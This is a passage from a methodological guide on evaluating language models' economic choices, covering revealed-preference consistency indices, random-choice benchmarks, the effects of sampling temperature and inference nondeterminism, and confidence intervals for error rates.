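The last two columns show the variations. In one, the prompt gave prices as the number of points one unit of a good would cost, instead of how much of the good one point would buy. The budgets were unchanged. In the other, the model picked from a list of eleven allocations. Both changes made people less consistent in some domains, but the drops were larger for GPT-3.5.

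Raising the temperature to 0.5 and then 1 had little effect on the index. But the share of invalid responses rose to 4.7% and then 9.8%, and Chen and colleagues analysed only the valid ones. If higher temperatures mainly turned confused answers into unusable ones, the index wouldn't show it.

### The same task on later models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks on four models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran each version 100 times at the model's default temperature. In the baseline, the model answered one question at a time with the earlier conversation in its context. They also tried putting all 25 questions in one prompt and offering a list of 21 allocations.

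| Model | Risk, baseline | Risk, one prompt | Risk, list | Social, baseline | Social, one prompt | Social, list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

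The answer format affected the two small models but no longer affected the two larger ones. Multiplying the stakes by 1,000 also lowered Qwen's index from 0.980 to 0.802 in the risk task, although a consistent agent can have different tastes at different stakes without contradicting itself within a run.

Giving the models a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation made no detectable difference. This conflicts with a 2025 study by Wen, which, according to Andrews, found that expert roles substantially reduced consistency.

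Wang, Yao and colleagues also tested temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and found no significant effect on any of the four models, possibly because a model that assigns one answer a much higher probability than the others will usually give that answer at any of these temperatures.

In the risk task, the prompt included an instruction to maximise the payoff. Putting all 100 points on the asset with the higher return maximises the average payoff, and a model that always did so would have an index of exactly 1. The perfect scores may therefore reflect how well the models followed this instruction.

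### How often random choices pass

A high index means little if random choices would also produce one. If every budget has the same prices and only the income changes, no set of purchases that spends the whole income can violate the axiom, because the bundles bought with larger budgets are unaffordable on smaller ones. To check for this problem, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 simulating shoppers who choose a random point on each budget line. The share of simulated shoppers who violate the axiom is the test's power against random choice.

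The two budgets in the worked example make a very weak test. A contradiction requires the shopper to buy fewer than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so a random shopper violates the axiom only one time in nine. The test becomes much stronger if the shopper faces each budget repeatedly:

| Choices from each budget | Random shoppers who pass | Their average index |
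| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 0.70 |
| 25 | under 0.01% | 0.59 |

Random shoppers who make one choice from each budget average 0.98, the same as the people in Chen and colleagues' risk task. But the people took a much stronger test, because 99.9% of random shoppers violated the axiom on the study's 25 budgets.

Chen and colleagues also report that the model's index exceeded the average for random choices on the same budgets by 0.274 to 0.281, so random choices averaged about 0.72. The model's 0.698 in the reworded social task is therefore no better than random.

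### Simple rules that score perfectly

Bronars's test can rule out luck, but a model that follows a fixed rule, such as splitting the points 50–50 every time, can pass however strong the design is. An equal split maximises the product of the two quantities, so the index is 1 even if the model doesn't use the prices.

Chen and colleagues worried that the model's answers might cluster in one place, so they measured whether it bought less of a good when the good's relative price rose. They found correlations close to −1. But the 50–50 rule would also pass this check, because 50 points buy less of a good when its price rises.

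Judging by its estimated tastes, GPT-3.5 may have used a slightly different rule. In the original task, the estimates for all four domains are close to those of an agent that maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. Such an agent divides its points in proportion to the two returns in the prompt. If one point buys $0.80 of one asset or $0.20 of the other, it puts 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. GPT-3.5 may have applied this arithmetic to meat and tomatoes as well as to money now and money later. People's estimated tastes varied much more between domains.

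A model that always chooses the first option can also look consistent. In both studies, the first option listed put everything on the second good, so a model that always picked it would have an index of 1, like the earlier model that bought only bread. Randomizing the order of the options in every question prevents this.

### Moral choices compared with random data

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used a design that gives no advantage to a fixed position. In October 2024, 39 models rated five moral statements from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Then, in 160 rounds, they chose among 100 complete sets of ratings.

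A linear constraint replaced the budget. Starting from an extreme set of ratings, such as all zeros, a model could move its ratings a total distance of 12, with changes to one of the five statements counting double. The 32 extreme sets and five choices of which statement counts double give the 160 rounds.

Several models chose "Option 1" throughout. Because Seror drew each list at random, this amounts to choosing at random.

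For each model, Seror then built 1,000 artificial data sets by picking one option at random from each list given to the model. A model passes at the 5% level if at most 5% of these data sets have an index at least as high as its own. Seven models passed at this level, and two of them, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, also passed at 1%. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed at 5% by chance. Seven is clearly more than that, but one or two of the seven may still have passed by chance.

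The lowest index among the seven was 0.333, which is better than random choice in Seror's design. In Chen and colleagues' reworded social task, 0.698 is no better than random, so indices from different designs can't be compared without each design's random benchmark.

Seror thinks the raw index values are too low because the index treats a model as having rejected every set of ratings within the constraint, when each list contained only 100 of them and may have omitted the one the model would have chosen. The comparison with random data sets is still fair because they come from the same lists. This comparison can show that a model's choices aren't random, but it doesn't provide a confidence interval for the index.

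Researchers have also adapted revealed preference to agents for which paying attention takes effort. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) tested language models on tasks such as classifying hate speech and found that some utility function and some attention cost could together explain the choices. This test is easier to pass than one without attention costs, because inattention can account for some mistakes.

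### Why an interval is hard to define

Adding choices changes what the efficiency index measures, whereas adding answers to an error-rate estimate only makes it more precise. Another purchase can create a new contradiction but can't remove an old one, so the index can only fall or stay the same. The random shoppers in the table behave the same way in every row, yet their average index falls from 0.98 to 0.59. The estimand must therefore include the number of budgets and how the researcher draws them.

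This also complicates comparisons with people. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports an average index of 0.870 for 154 people who each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. Chen and colleagues' participants averaged at least 0.963 with 25 choices between two goods. Differences between the tests may explain this gap as much as differences between the participants.

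The ordinary bootstrap fails if the researcher resamples individual choices. Drawing 25 choices with replacement leaves out about nine of them on average, and the duplicates create no new contradictions, so the resampled index can never be lower than the original. If a run contains a single conflict between two choices, about 60% of the resamples will miss at least one of the two and have an index of 1. The resulting confidence interval lies entirely at or above the estimate, even though a new run could easily have a lower index.

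Resampling whole runs works better because each run of 25 decisions gives one index, so the mean over many independent runs is an ordinary average of independent values. The confidence interval is then for the average index of a 25-decision run with a given model, prompt, temperature and method of drawing prices.

With few runs, the cap at 1 still makes the standard confidence interval unreliable. If 19 runs score 1 and one scores 0.96, the standard formula gives an interval from 0.994 to 1.002, which includes impossible values. If every run scores 1, the interval has zero width, even though the next run might contain a violation. Reporting the share of runs that violate the axiom avoids both problems if the researcher uses an interval suited to small proportions.

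Resampling runs doesn't measure the effect of changing the prompt. Chen and colleagues' rewording lowered the index in the social task by 0.299, an effect that more runs with the original wording would not have shown.

It also doesn't measure consistency between runs. Suppose that, in the worked example, the model buys (2, 4) in one run and (4, 2) in another. Each run has an index of 1 on its own, but the two purchases together have an index of 0.8. This inconsistency matters to a user who starts a new conversation for every decision.

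Some evidence on this question comes from one of Chen and colleagues' power checks, in which they built artificial shoppers by drawing 25 choices at random from the model's actual ones. These shoppers violated GARP 7.9% of the time for risk (compared with 5% for the model's own runs), 26.3% for time (11%), 26.0% for social choices (19%) and 8.5% for food (8%). Shoppers built the same way from people's choices violated GARP at least 95% of the time, because people's tastes differ.

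That check used the runs at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the model's estimated tastes varied more from run to run in all four domains, while the average index within a run hardly changed. Raising the temperature may therefore have made the model less consistent between conversations without affecting the published index.

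## What sampling temperature does to the estimate

The same model can have very different error rates at different sampling temperatures. When the model makes a choice with a single token, a short formula relates its error rate to the temperature. Most real choices take more than one token, and the formula is not reliable for them.

### A choice made with one token

Suppose a model must answer A or B, A is the better option, and every other token is very unlikely. With both scores divided by T, the probability of answering B is

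P(B) = exp(score of B / T) / (exp(score of A / T) + exp(score of B / T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(score of B / T) leaves only the score gap *g*, which is the score of A minus the score of B:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(g/T))

The gap is positive when the model favours the right answer and negative when it favours the wrong one. The last column of the table combines the two kinds of problem.

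| Temperature | Error rate, g = 2 | Error rate, g = −2 | 90% of problems with g = 2, 10% with g = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.195 |
| 1.5 | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.267 |

If the software reports token probabilities, a researcher can calculate this curve from one call per problem. At T = 1 the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so a model that gives A a probability of 88% and B 12% has a gap of ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The formula then gives the error rate at any other temperature.

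### Mistakes that remain at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling randomness but keeps the systematic mistakes. In the mixed case, the model at temperature 0 gets the same 10% of the problems wrong every time. Raising the temperature to 1 adds errors among the other 90% and corrects about an eighth of the original mistakes, so the error rate nearly doubles.

Raising the temperature can also make a model more accurate. Suppose the gap is 6 on 70% of the problems and −0.5 on the other 30%. The error rate falls from 0.30 at T = 0 to 0.19 at T = 1, because the model was nearly indifferent on the problems it got wrong. In general, a small rise from 0 mostly affects the problems with gaps closest to zero, so it lowers the error rate if the model was getting those wrong and raises it if the model was getting them right.

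A flat error rate is therefore hard to interpret. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three small open-weight models 240 arithmetic problems and told them to answer with only the final number. Between T = 0 and T = 1, accuracy went from 11.7% to 12.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 30.4% to 30.3% for Mixtral-8x7B. It fell from 5.8% to 3.8% for OLMoE-7B, the only model not trained to follow instructions.

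Grover concludes that instruction training protects models from the effects of temperature. But Qwen got 88% of the problems wrong at T = 0, so random sampling had many mistakes it could correct. Its score could have stayed flat as temperature rose because its answers rarely changed, or because new errors offset the corrections. Comparing the answers problem by problem would show which happened.

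The result for OLMoE also depends on the parser, which took the first whole number in each output as the answer. OLMoE almost always wrote extra text. If it began by repeating the question, the parser would have scored a number from the question.

### The other three measures

Payoff loss can fall while the error rate rises. In the mixed case, for example, an error might cost $1 on the problems with a gap of 2 and $10 on those with a gap of −2. At T = 0 the model then loses an average of $1.00 per problem, all of it on the $10 problems. At T = 1 its error rate is almost twice as high, but its average loss falls to $0.99 because it gets some of the $10 problems right.

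For choice sensitivity, a simple law holds if score gaps are proportional to utility gaps. Write the score gap as g = k·d, where *d* is the difference in utility and *k* is a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp((k/T)·d)), so λ = k/T

Doubling the temperature then halves λ. Systematic mistakes break this law. If the options in every problem are $1 apart, the fitted values are:

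| Temperature | λ, g = 2 on every problem | λ, mixed case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | infinite | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.01 |

When a model makes systematic mistakes, λ starts at a finite value and barely changes at low temperatures. A softmax fit treats these mistakes as noise, and changing the temperature can't remove them.

No comparable formula exists for the efficiency index, because the index depends on which purchases conflict with each other. Temperatures up to 1 had little effect in the budget studies, as would be expected if the gaps between token scores were large. With a gap of 10, a model picks the lower-scoring of two tokens about once in 22,000 answers at T = 1 and about once in 790 at T = 1.5.

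### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the answer token mostly follows from that reasoning. The gap between the two answer tokens at the end is therefore a poor predictor of how often the model would choose each option.

At T = 0 the model may always follow the most common line of reasoning even though it leads to a minority answer. Suppose the reasoning can start in three ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at T = 1. The first start leads to the wrong answer and the other two lead to the right one. At T = 0 the model always takes the first start, so its error rate is 1, compared with 0.47 at T = 0.5 and 0.40 at T = 1.

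Long reasoning can also make a model much more sensitive to temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 each token has a 0.1% chance of being a slip that ruins the answer. Over 1,000 tokens, 63% of answers would contain at least one slip. At T = 0.7 the chance per token falls to about 0.005%, and 5% of answers would contain one. At T = 0.5, about 0.1% would.

Models that notice and correct their own mistakes would be less sensitive to temperature than this. If many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, temperature may hardly matter. The direction and size of the effect have to be measured.

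### Truncation and provider settings

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* highest-scoring tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

With two options and a top-p of 0.95, the software discards the lower-scoring option whenever the other has a probability of 95% or more. If the software applies the temperature first, this happens when g/T is at least ln 19 ≈ 2.94. A model with a gap of 2 then has an error rate of exactly 0 at any temperature up to about 0.68, and just above that its error rate jumps to 0.05. Without truncation, its error rate at T = 0.5 would be 0.018.

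Providers also limit the temperature range. *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interface accepts temperatures from 0 to 1 and OpenAI's from 0 to 2. If a provider ignores the requested temperature for some model, the temperature given in a paper is only the one the researcher requested. A researcher can check for this by sending the same prompts at the lowest and highest settings and comparing how much the answers vary.

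Even with identical software, the same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models. If one model's token scores are all twice as large as another's, it behaves at T = 1 as the other does at T = 0.5. Helzner adds that training after the initial stage may keep a model's choice stable while its wording varies.

### A matching study at one temperature

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, ran their experiment at a temperature of 0.7, a value they took from earlier studies. They note that temperature may influence the results, but they did not vary it.

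The researchers simulated markets with five applicants and five places, such as job seekers and companies. GPT-5.2, with reasoning set to "none", and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the applicants. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, and the researchers ran each combination of market, model and rules 100 times. They counted a submitted ranking as truthful only if it exactly matched the applicant's assigned preferences.

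Truthful ranking is a dominant strategy under deferred acceptance. In the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison with people, 95% of the models' rankings were truthful, compared with about 55% in the human experiment. Hoshino and colleagues also tested a variant that removes some applications that block other applicants without helping the person who made them. Lying can sometimes benefit an applicant under that variant, and the models were truthful 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for people.

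When applicants chose in a random order, 99% to 100% of the models' rankings were truthful. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants swap their priorities at different places, typically 70% to 90% of Gemini's rankings were truthful, although truthful ranking is a dominant strategy under both methods.

The example prompt for deferred acceptance in the study's appendix includes the extra stage that belongs to the variant. This is probably a misprint, because the two rates differed, and they should have been about the same if the models had received the same rules in both conditions.

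A 95% rate of truthful rankings at T = 0.7 implies an error rate of 0.05, which could have very different causes. Each ranking can be treated as a single choice between a truthful and an untruthful list. If the truthful list scored 2.06 higher on every problem, the error rate would be 0.05 at T = 0.7 and 0 at T = 0. If the model were instead certain of the wrong answer on 5% of problems and certain of the right one on the rest, the error rate would be 0.05 at both temperatures. Measuring the error rate at a second temperature would help to tell these cases apart.

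The two models also had different sampling settings despite sharing a temperature, so the comparison between them is less controlled. Gemini ran with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k fixed at 64, while GPT-5.2 ran with a top-p of 1, which discards no tokens. In a choice between two tokens at T = 0.7, a logit gap of 2.1 would give Gemini an error rate of 0 and GPT-5.2 an error rate of about 0.05.

The error rate here is a poor measure of payoff loss, because under deferred acceptance an applicant who lists two places in the wrong order loses nothing if both rank below the place they end up with.

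### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

At T = 0 the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different completions among 1,000 generated from one prompt at T = 0.

Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

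Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows why this explanation is incomplete. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. The explanation leaves out batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the lab used software that kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

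Setting a random seed doesn't remove the variation from batching. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draws used in sampling, but batching changes the scores themselves.

These differences are tiny, so they change the top token only when the two highest scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. If this happens early in a long answer, the rest of the reasoning can change too.

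The same numerical noise also affects sampling at temperatures above 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it for several models and processors and found that it matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This pattern follows from the softmax formula. At temperature T, a small change in the score gap changes a probability P by about P(1 − P)/T times that amount, so the effect is about 25 times as large at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.99.

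An error rate at T = 0 is therefore still an average over server conditions. If 5 of 100 problems are near-ties and the model gets each wrong half the time, the error rates from repeated runs at T = 0 would typically differ by one or two percentage points.

### Helzner's temperature experiment

Helzner directly tested how temperature affects λ and published the full results in July 2026. The test used two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two tasks. In one, the model chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other, it chose between bets on coloured balls in an urn, with prizes from $0 to $3. Some urns had known contents, while others, modelled on Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments, had mostly unknown contents.

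For each model and task, the procedure at each of five temperatures was as follows:

1. The model wrote a short assessment of each of 30 claims or bets.
2. Other software converted each assessment into a list of 32 numbers.
3. The model read the assessments for two to four of the items and chose one. It faced about 100 such problems, each in three different orders, for about 300 choices.
4. Helzner fitted the softmax model to those choices, estimating λ along with the model's beliefs and utilities.

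In one insurance problem, the options included a claim for a $60,000 theft from a business where there was no forced entry, access to keys was restricted and the cameras were broken. At T = 0, GPT-4o chose to investigate that claim in all three orders of the options.

The temperatures differed between the models because of the providers' limits. GPT-4o ran at 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5, and Claude ran at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Helzner then fitted a straight line to each model's five estimates of λ. The slope is the change in λ per unit of temperature, with utilities on Helzner's scale from 0 to 1.

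| Model and task | Slope | 90% credible interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

An error in the formula made three of these slopes 25% steeper in earlier drafts. The report on GPT-4o and urns, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), contains the same error and gives a slope of −48. The error did not affect the probabilities in the last column.

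GPT-4o became less sensitive to utility as the temperature rose. On the urn task, its estimated λ fell from 110 at T = 0 to 107 at 0.3, 99 at 0.7, 84 at 1 and 52 at 1.5. For two bets whose expected utilities differ by 0.02, that drop raises the error rate from 10% to 26%.

Most of the evidence that λ falls with temperature on the urn task comes from the highest temperature, T = 1.5. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* gives a probability of 0.98 that λ was higher at T = 0 than at T = 1.5, but only 0.79 that it was higher than at T = 1. Recalculating the slope without T = 1.5, from the published means and standard deviations, gives about −26, with a probability of about 0.77 that it is negative. For Claude, the probability on the same task and over the same range of temperatures was also 0.77.

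Claude's estimates were 71, 53, 73, 71 and 55 on insurance and 85, 56, 82, 53 and 66 on urns, with no clear trend. Helzner does not conclude that temperature has no effect on Claude. The slope on the insurance task has a standard deviation of about 22, so the true slope would have to be about 1.645 × 22 ≈ 36 for the experiment to detect it reliably. A slope that steep would cut λ roughly in half between T = 0 and T = 1. The experiment would probably have missed a slope as large as GPT-4o's.

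Claude's narrower range of temperatures is part of the problem. Even if λ were estimated equally precisely at each temperature, Claude's slope would be about 1.4 times less precise than GPT-4o's. Helzner also compared the two models on the insurance task. The probability that GPT-4o had the steeper decline was 0.82 with or without the data at T = 1.5, which is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

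The results for GPT-4o don't fit the 1/T law. Under that law, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would divide λ by five, from 107 to 21, but λ only fell to 52. Uncertainty in the estimates probably doesn't explain the difference. The top of the interval at T = 0.3 is 164, and a fifth of that is 33, which is below the bottom of the interval at T = 1.5.

The curve looks more like the mixed case, where λ also falls by about half between T = 0 and T = 1.5. GPT-4o may have been inconsistent in ways that don't come from sampling, for example by changing its choice when the options were reordered. Consistent mistakes about particular bets are a less likely cause, because they could be fitted as unusual beliefs. The prior may also have flattened the curve by pulling the highest estimates down.

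The experiment varied the temperature for both the written assessments and the choices based on them, so it can't show which step the temperature affected. It also used only one set of 30 assessments at each temperature. A new set at the same temperature might give a different λ, and the confidence intervals don't include this variation. It could account for some of the jumps in Claude's estimates.

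### Which temperature to report

The error rate depends on temperature, so the estimand has to specify the temperature. The main choices are the temperature at which people will use the model, temperature 0, and a curve over several temperatures.

The deployed temperature is the right choice for predicting what users will experience. A company that runs a purchasing agent at T = 0.7 needs the error rate at 0.7, with the same top-p, top-k and reasoning settings. Random errors cost it as much as systematic ones. But the estimate may stop applying if the company changes any of these settings, and it doesn't show whether a lower temperature would help.

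Temperature 0 is better for studying systematic mistakes, such as misunderstanding an auction, because it keeps sampling noise out of the answers. Repeating a question at T = 0 usually adds little, so the budget can go towards more problems. But T = 0 hides how close each decision was, since a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 both give an error rate of 0. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly against deterministic output, on the grounds that variation is an important part of how these models behave. If a model reasons before answering, its answer at T = 0 may not even be the one it gives most often when sampled.

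Measuring a curve takes more work but can separate the two kinds of error. It also helps when comparing two models, because their ranking can depend on the temperature. Suppose model M has a score gap of 2 on every problem, while model N has a gap of 6 on 95% of problems and −6 on the other 5%.

| Temperature | Error rate, model M | Error rate, model N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
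| 1 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| 1.5 | 0.209 | 0.066 |

M would rank first in a study at T = 0, but N would rank first in a study at T = 1. A researcher who needs one number can average the error rates, weighting each temperature by how often people use it. For a company that makes half its calls at T = 0 and half at T = 1, the error rate would be 0.060 with M and 0.051 with N.

A temperature should also be reported with the model version and date. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that a provider can replace the model behind a name without telling users. Two points on the same curve might therefore come from different models if they were measured months apart.

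## Confidence intervals for an error rate

The usual formulas for the uncertainty in an error rate treat every answer as independent. That is reasonable when a model answers each problem once and the problems are a random sample from a larger set, but not when the model answers the same problem many times.

### Independent choices

Suppose a model makes *x* errors in *n* independent choices, so its estimated error rate is p̂ = x/n. The simplest interval assumes that p̂ is normally distributed around the true rate:

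p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The width of this normal interval depends on the estimated error rate, so a model that happens to make few errors gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by considering each possible true rate *p*. It includes *p* if p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, where the standard error comes from *p* instead of p̂. With z = 1.96, the limits are

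(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. For *x* observed errors, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the error rate at which *x* or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer would.

| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
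| 80 errors in 400 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| 2 errors in 20 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| 0 errors in 20 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.17 |

The normal interval is unreliable when errors are rare or the sample is small. If the true error rate is 2%, about 13% of studies with 100 choices will have no errors, which gives an interval of zero width. At this error rate and sample size, the normal interval contains the true rate only 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval.

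Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods more broadly. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula.) They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior came close to the intended coverage even in small samples.

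The Wilson interval's coverage can still drop below 95% for particular combinations of sample size and error rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the lowest coverage, 0.89, with 11 observations and a true accuracy of 95%. With two errors in 11, the interval starts at 0.051 and so misses the true error rate of 0.05. It also misses with more than two errors, and two or more errors happen about 10% of the time. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than it needs to be. It suits a safety claim, where an interval that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide.

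In an earlier guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended the normal formula and considered the bootstrap unnecessary except for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to using it for small ones, where a Wilson interval is more accurate and takes no more work.

### No observed errors

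If a model makes no errors in 300 choices, the normal interval runs from 0 to 0. So does the bootstrap interval, because every resample contains only correct answers. With the same data, the estimated choice sensitivity would be infinite.

The exact calculation gives a more useful answer. A model with a true error rate of *p* makes no errors in 300 choices with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

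p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.010

The one-sided 95% upper limit is therefore about 1%. For other sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is slightly higher, at 1.2%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. When a smaller sample contains no errors, the upper limit is much higher. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of the advice that language models give, reports a Wilson upper limit of 5.6% for a count of 0 in 65 responses.

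The 1% limit also depends on having 300 separate problems. If the model answered 30 problems ten times each, a cautious researcher would count only one answer per problem, which gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. The other 270 answers may add some information about new problems, but if none of the answers are wrong, the researcher can't tell how much.

### Several answers to each problem

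Suppose a model answers each of J problems K times, and let p_j be its true error rate on problem *j*. The variance of the estimated error rate has two parts:

variance = B/J + W/(J·K)

B is the variance of p_j between problems, and W is the average of p_j(1 − p_j), the variance within a problem. Adding problems reduces the contribution of both to the variance of the estimated error rate, while asking for more answers per problem reduces only W's contribution.

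The within-problem correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), measures how similar the answers to one problem are. It determines how many independent choices the data are worth:

equivalent number of independent choices = J·K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

For example, suppose a model answers each of 50 problems ten times and has an error rate of 0.10. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.09/500) ≈ 0.026 on either side. With a within-problem correlation of 0.6, B is 0.054 and W is 0.036. The variance is then 0.054/50 + 0.036/500 = 0.00115, which gives a margin of about 0.067.

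| Within-problem correlation | 95% margin | Equivalent independent choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.026 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 179 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 78 |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 50 |

Near temperature 0, the model gives almost the same answer to a problem every time, so 500 answers to 50 problems provide only about as much information as 50 answers. If the correlation between answers to the same problem is 0.6, even unlimited answers to those 50 problems would reduce the margin of error only from 0.067 to 0.064. Spreading the 500 answers over 100 problems would reduce it to 0.048.

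*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation on 99 programming problems. Sixteen models attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. With the more detailed prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 for the 14 models with consistent settings. On average, the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Intervals that treated the attempts as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

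These figures come from programming problems sampled at one low temperature, so a researcher studying economic choices should estimate the correlation from their own data. W is the average over problems of K/(K − 1) times p̂_j(1 − p̂_j), and B is the variance of p̂_j across problems minus W/K. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot study with two or three answers per problem to get rough values for W and B.

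The best number of answers per problem also depends on cost. Zhou and colleagues show that if writing a problem costs *c* times as much as collecting one answer, the most precise design for a given budget uses √(c·W/B) answers per problem. In the worked example, *c* = 10 gives between two and three answers per problem.

Zhang and Sarkar repeated each combination of model, game and opponent 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. Their bootstrap intervals that allowed for clustering were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. If all 20 answers had always been identical, the factor would have been √20 ≈ 4.5. For pooled results the factor was 7.6, which is probably too large for repeated answers alone to explain. Other trials in the pool likely resembled each other too.

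Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers agree more often, but it doesn't make the estimated error rate on new questions more precise. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the probability of a correct answer at T = 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and averaging repeated answers can remove the rest of the variance. At T = 0 each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4, and repetition can't reduce it. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. If the answer is a single token, using the model's token probabilities removes the variance within each question at any temperature.

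### New answers, new problems or new wordings

The right interval depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Each way of resampling the data describes a different population:

| What the researcher resamples | What the interval describes | 95% margin in the worked example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers within each problem | New answers to the same 50 problems | 0.017 |
| Whole problems with all their answers | New problems of the same kind | 0.067 |
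| Prompt wordings with all the answers to them | New wordings of the same problems | Cannot be estimated from one wording |

The naive margin of 0.026 is too wide for a rerun on the same problems and too narrow for a test on new ones. The first row is for checking whether a published score would come out the same in a second run, and the second is for predicting how often the model will err on problems it hasn't seen.

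The researcher has to test several wordings to generalise to new ones. Suppose four wordings of the same problems give error rates of 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.18. The average is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.029. With only four values, the standard error is itself a rough estimate, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, and collecting thousands more answers to these four wordings would hardly narrow it.

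*Not the Same Protector* (2026) gives Wilson intervals based on 30 responses per condition to a single scenario. It states that these intervals support no conclusions about how the models would behave in other scenarios.

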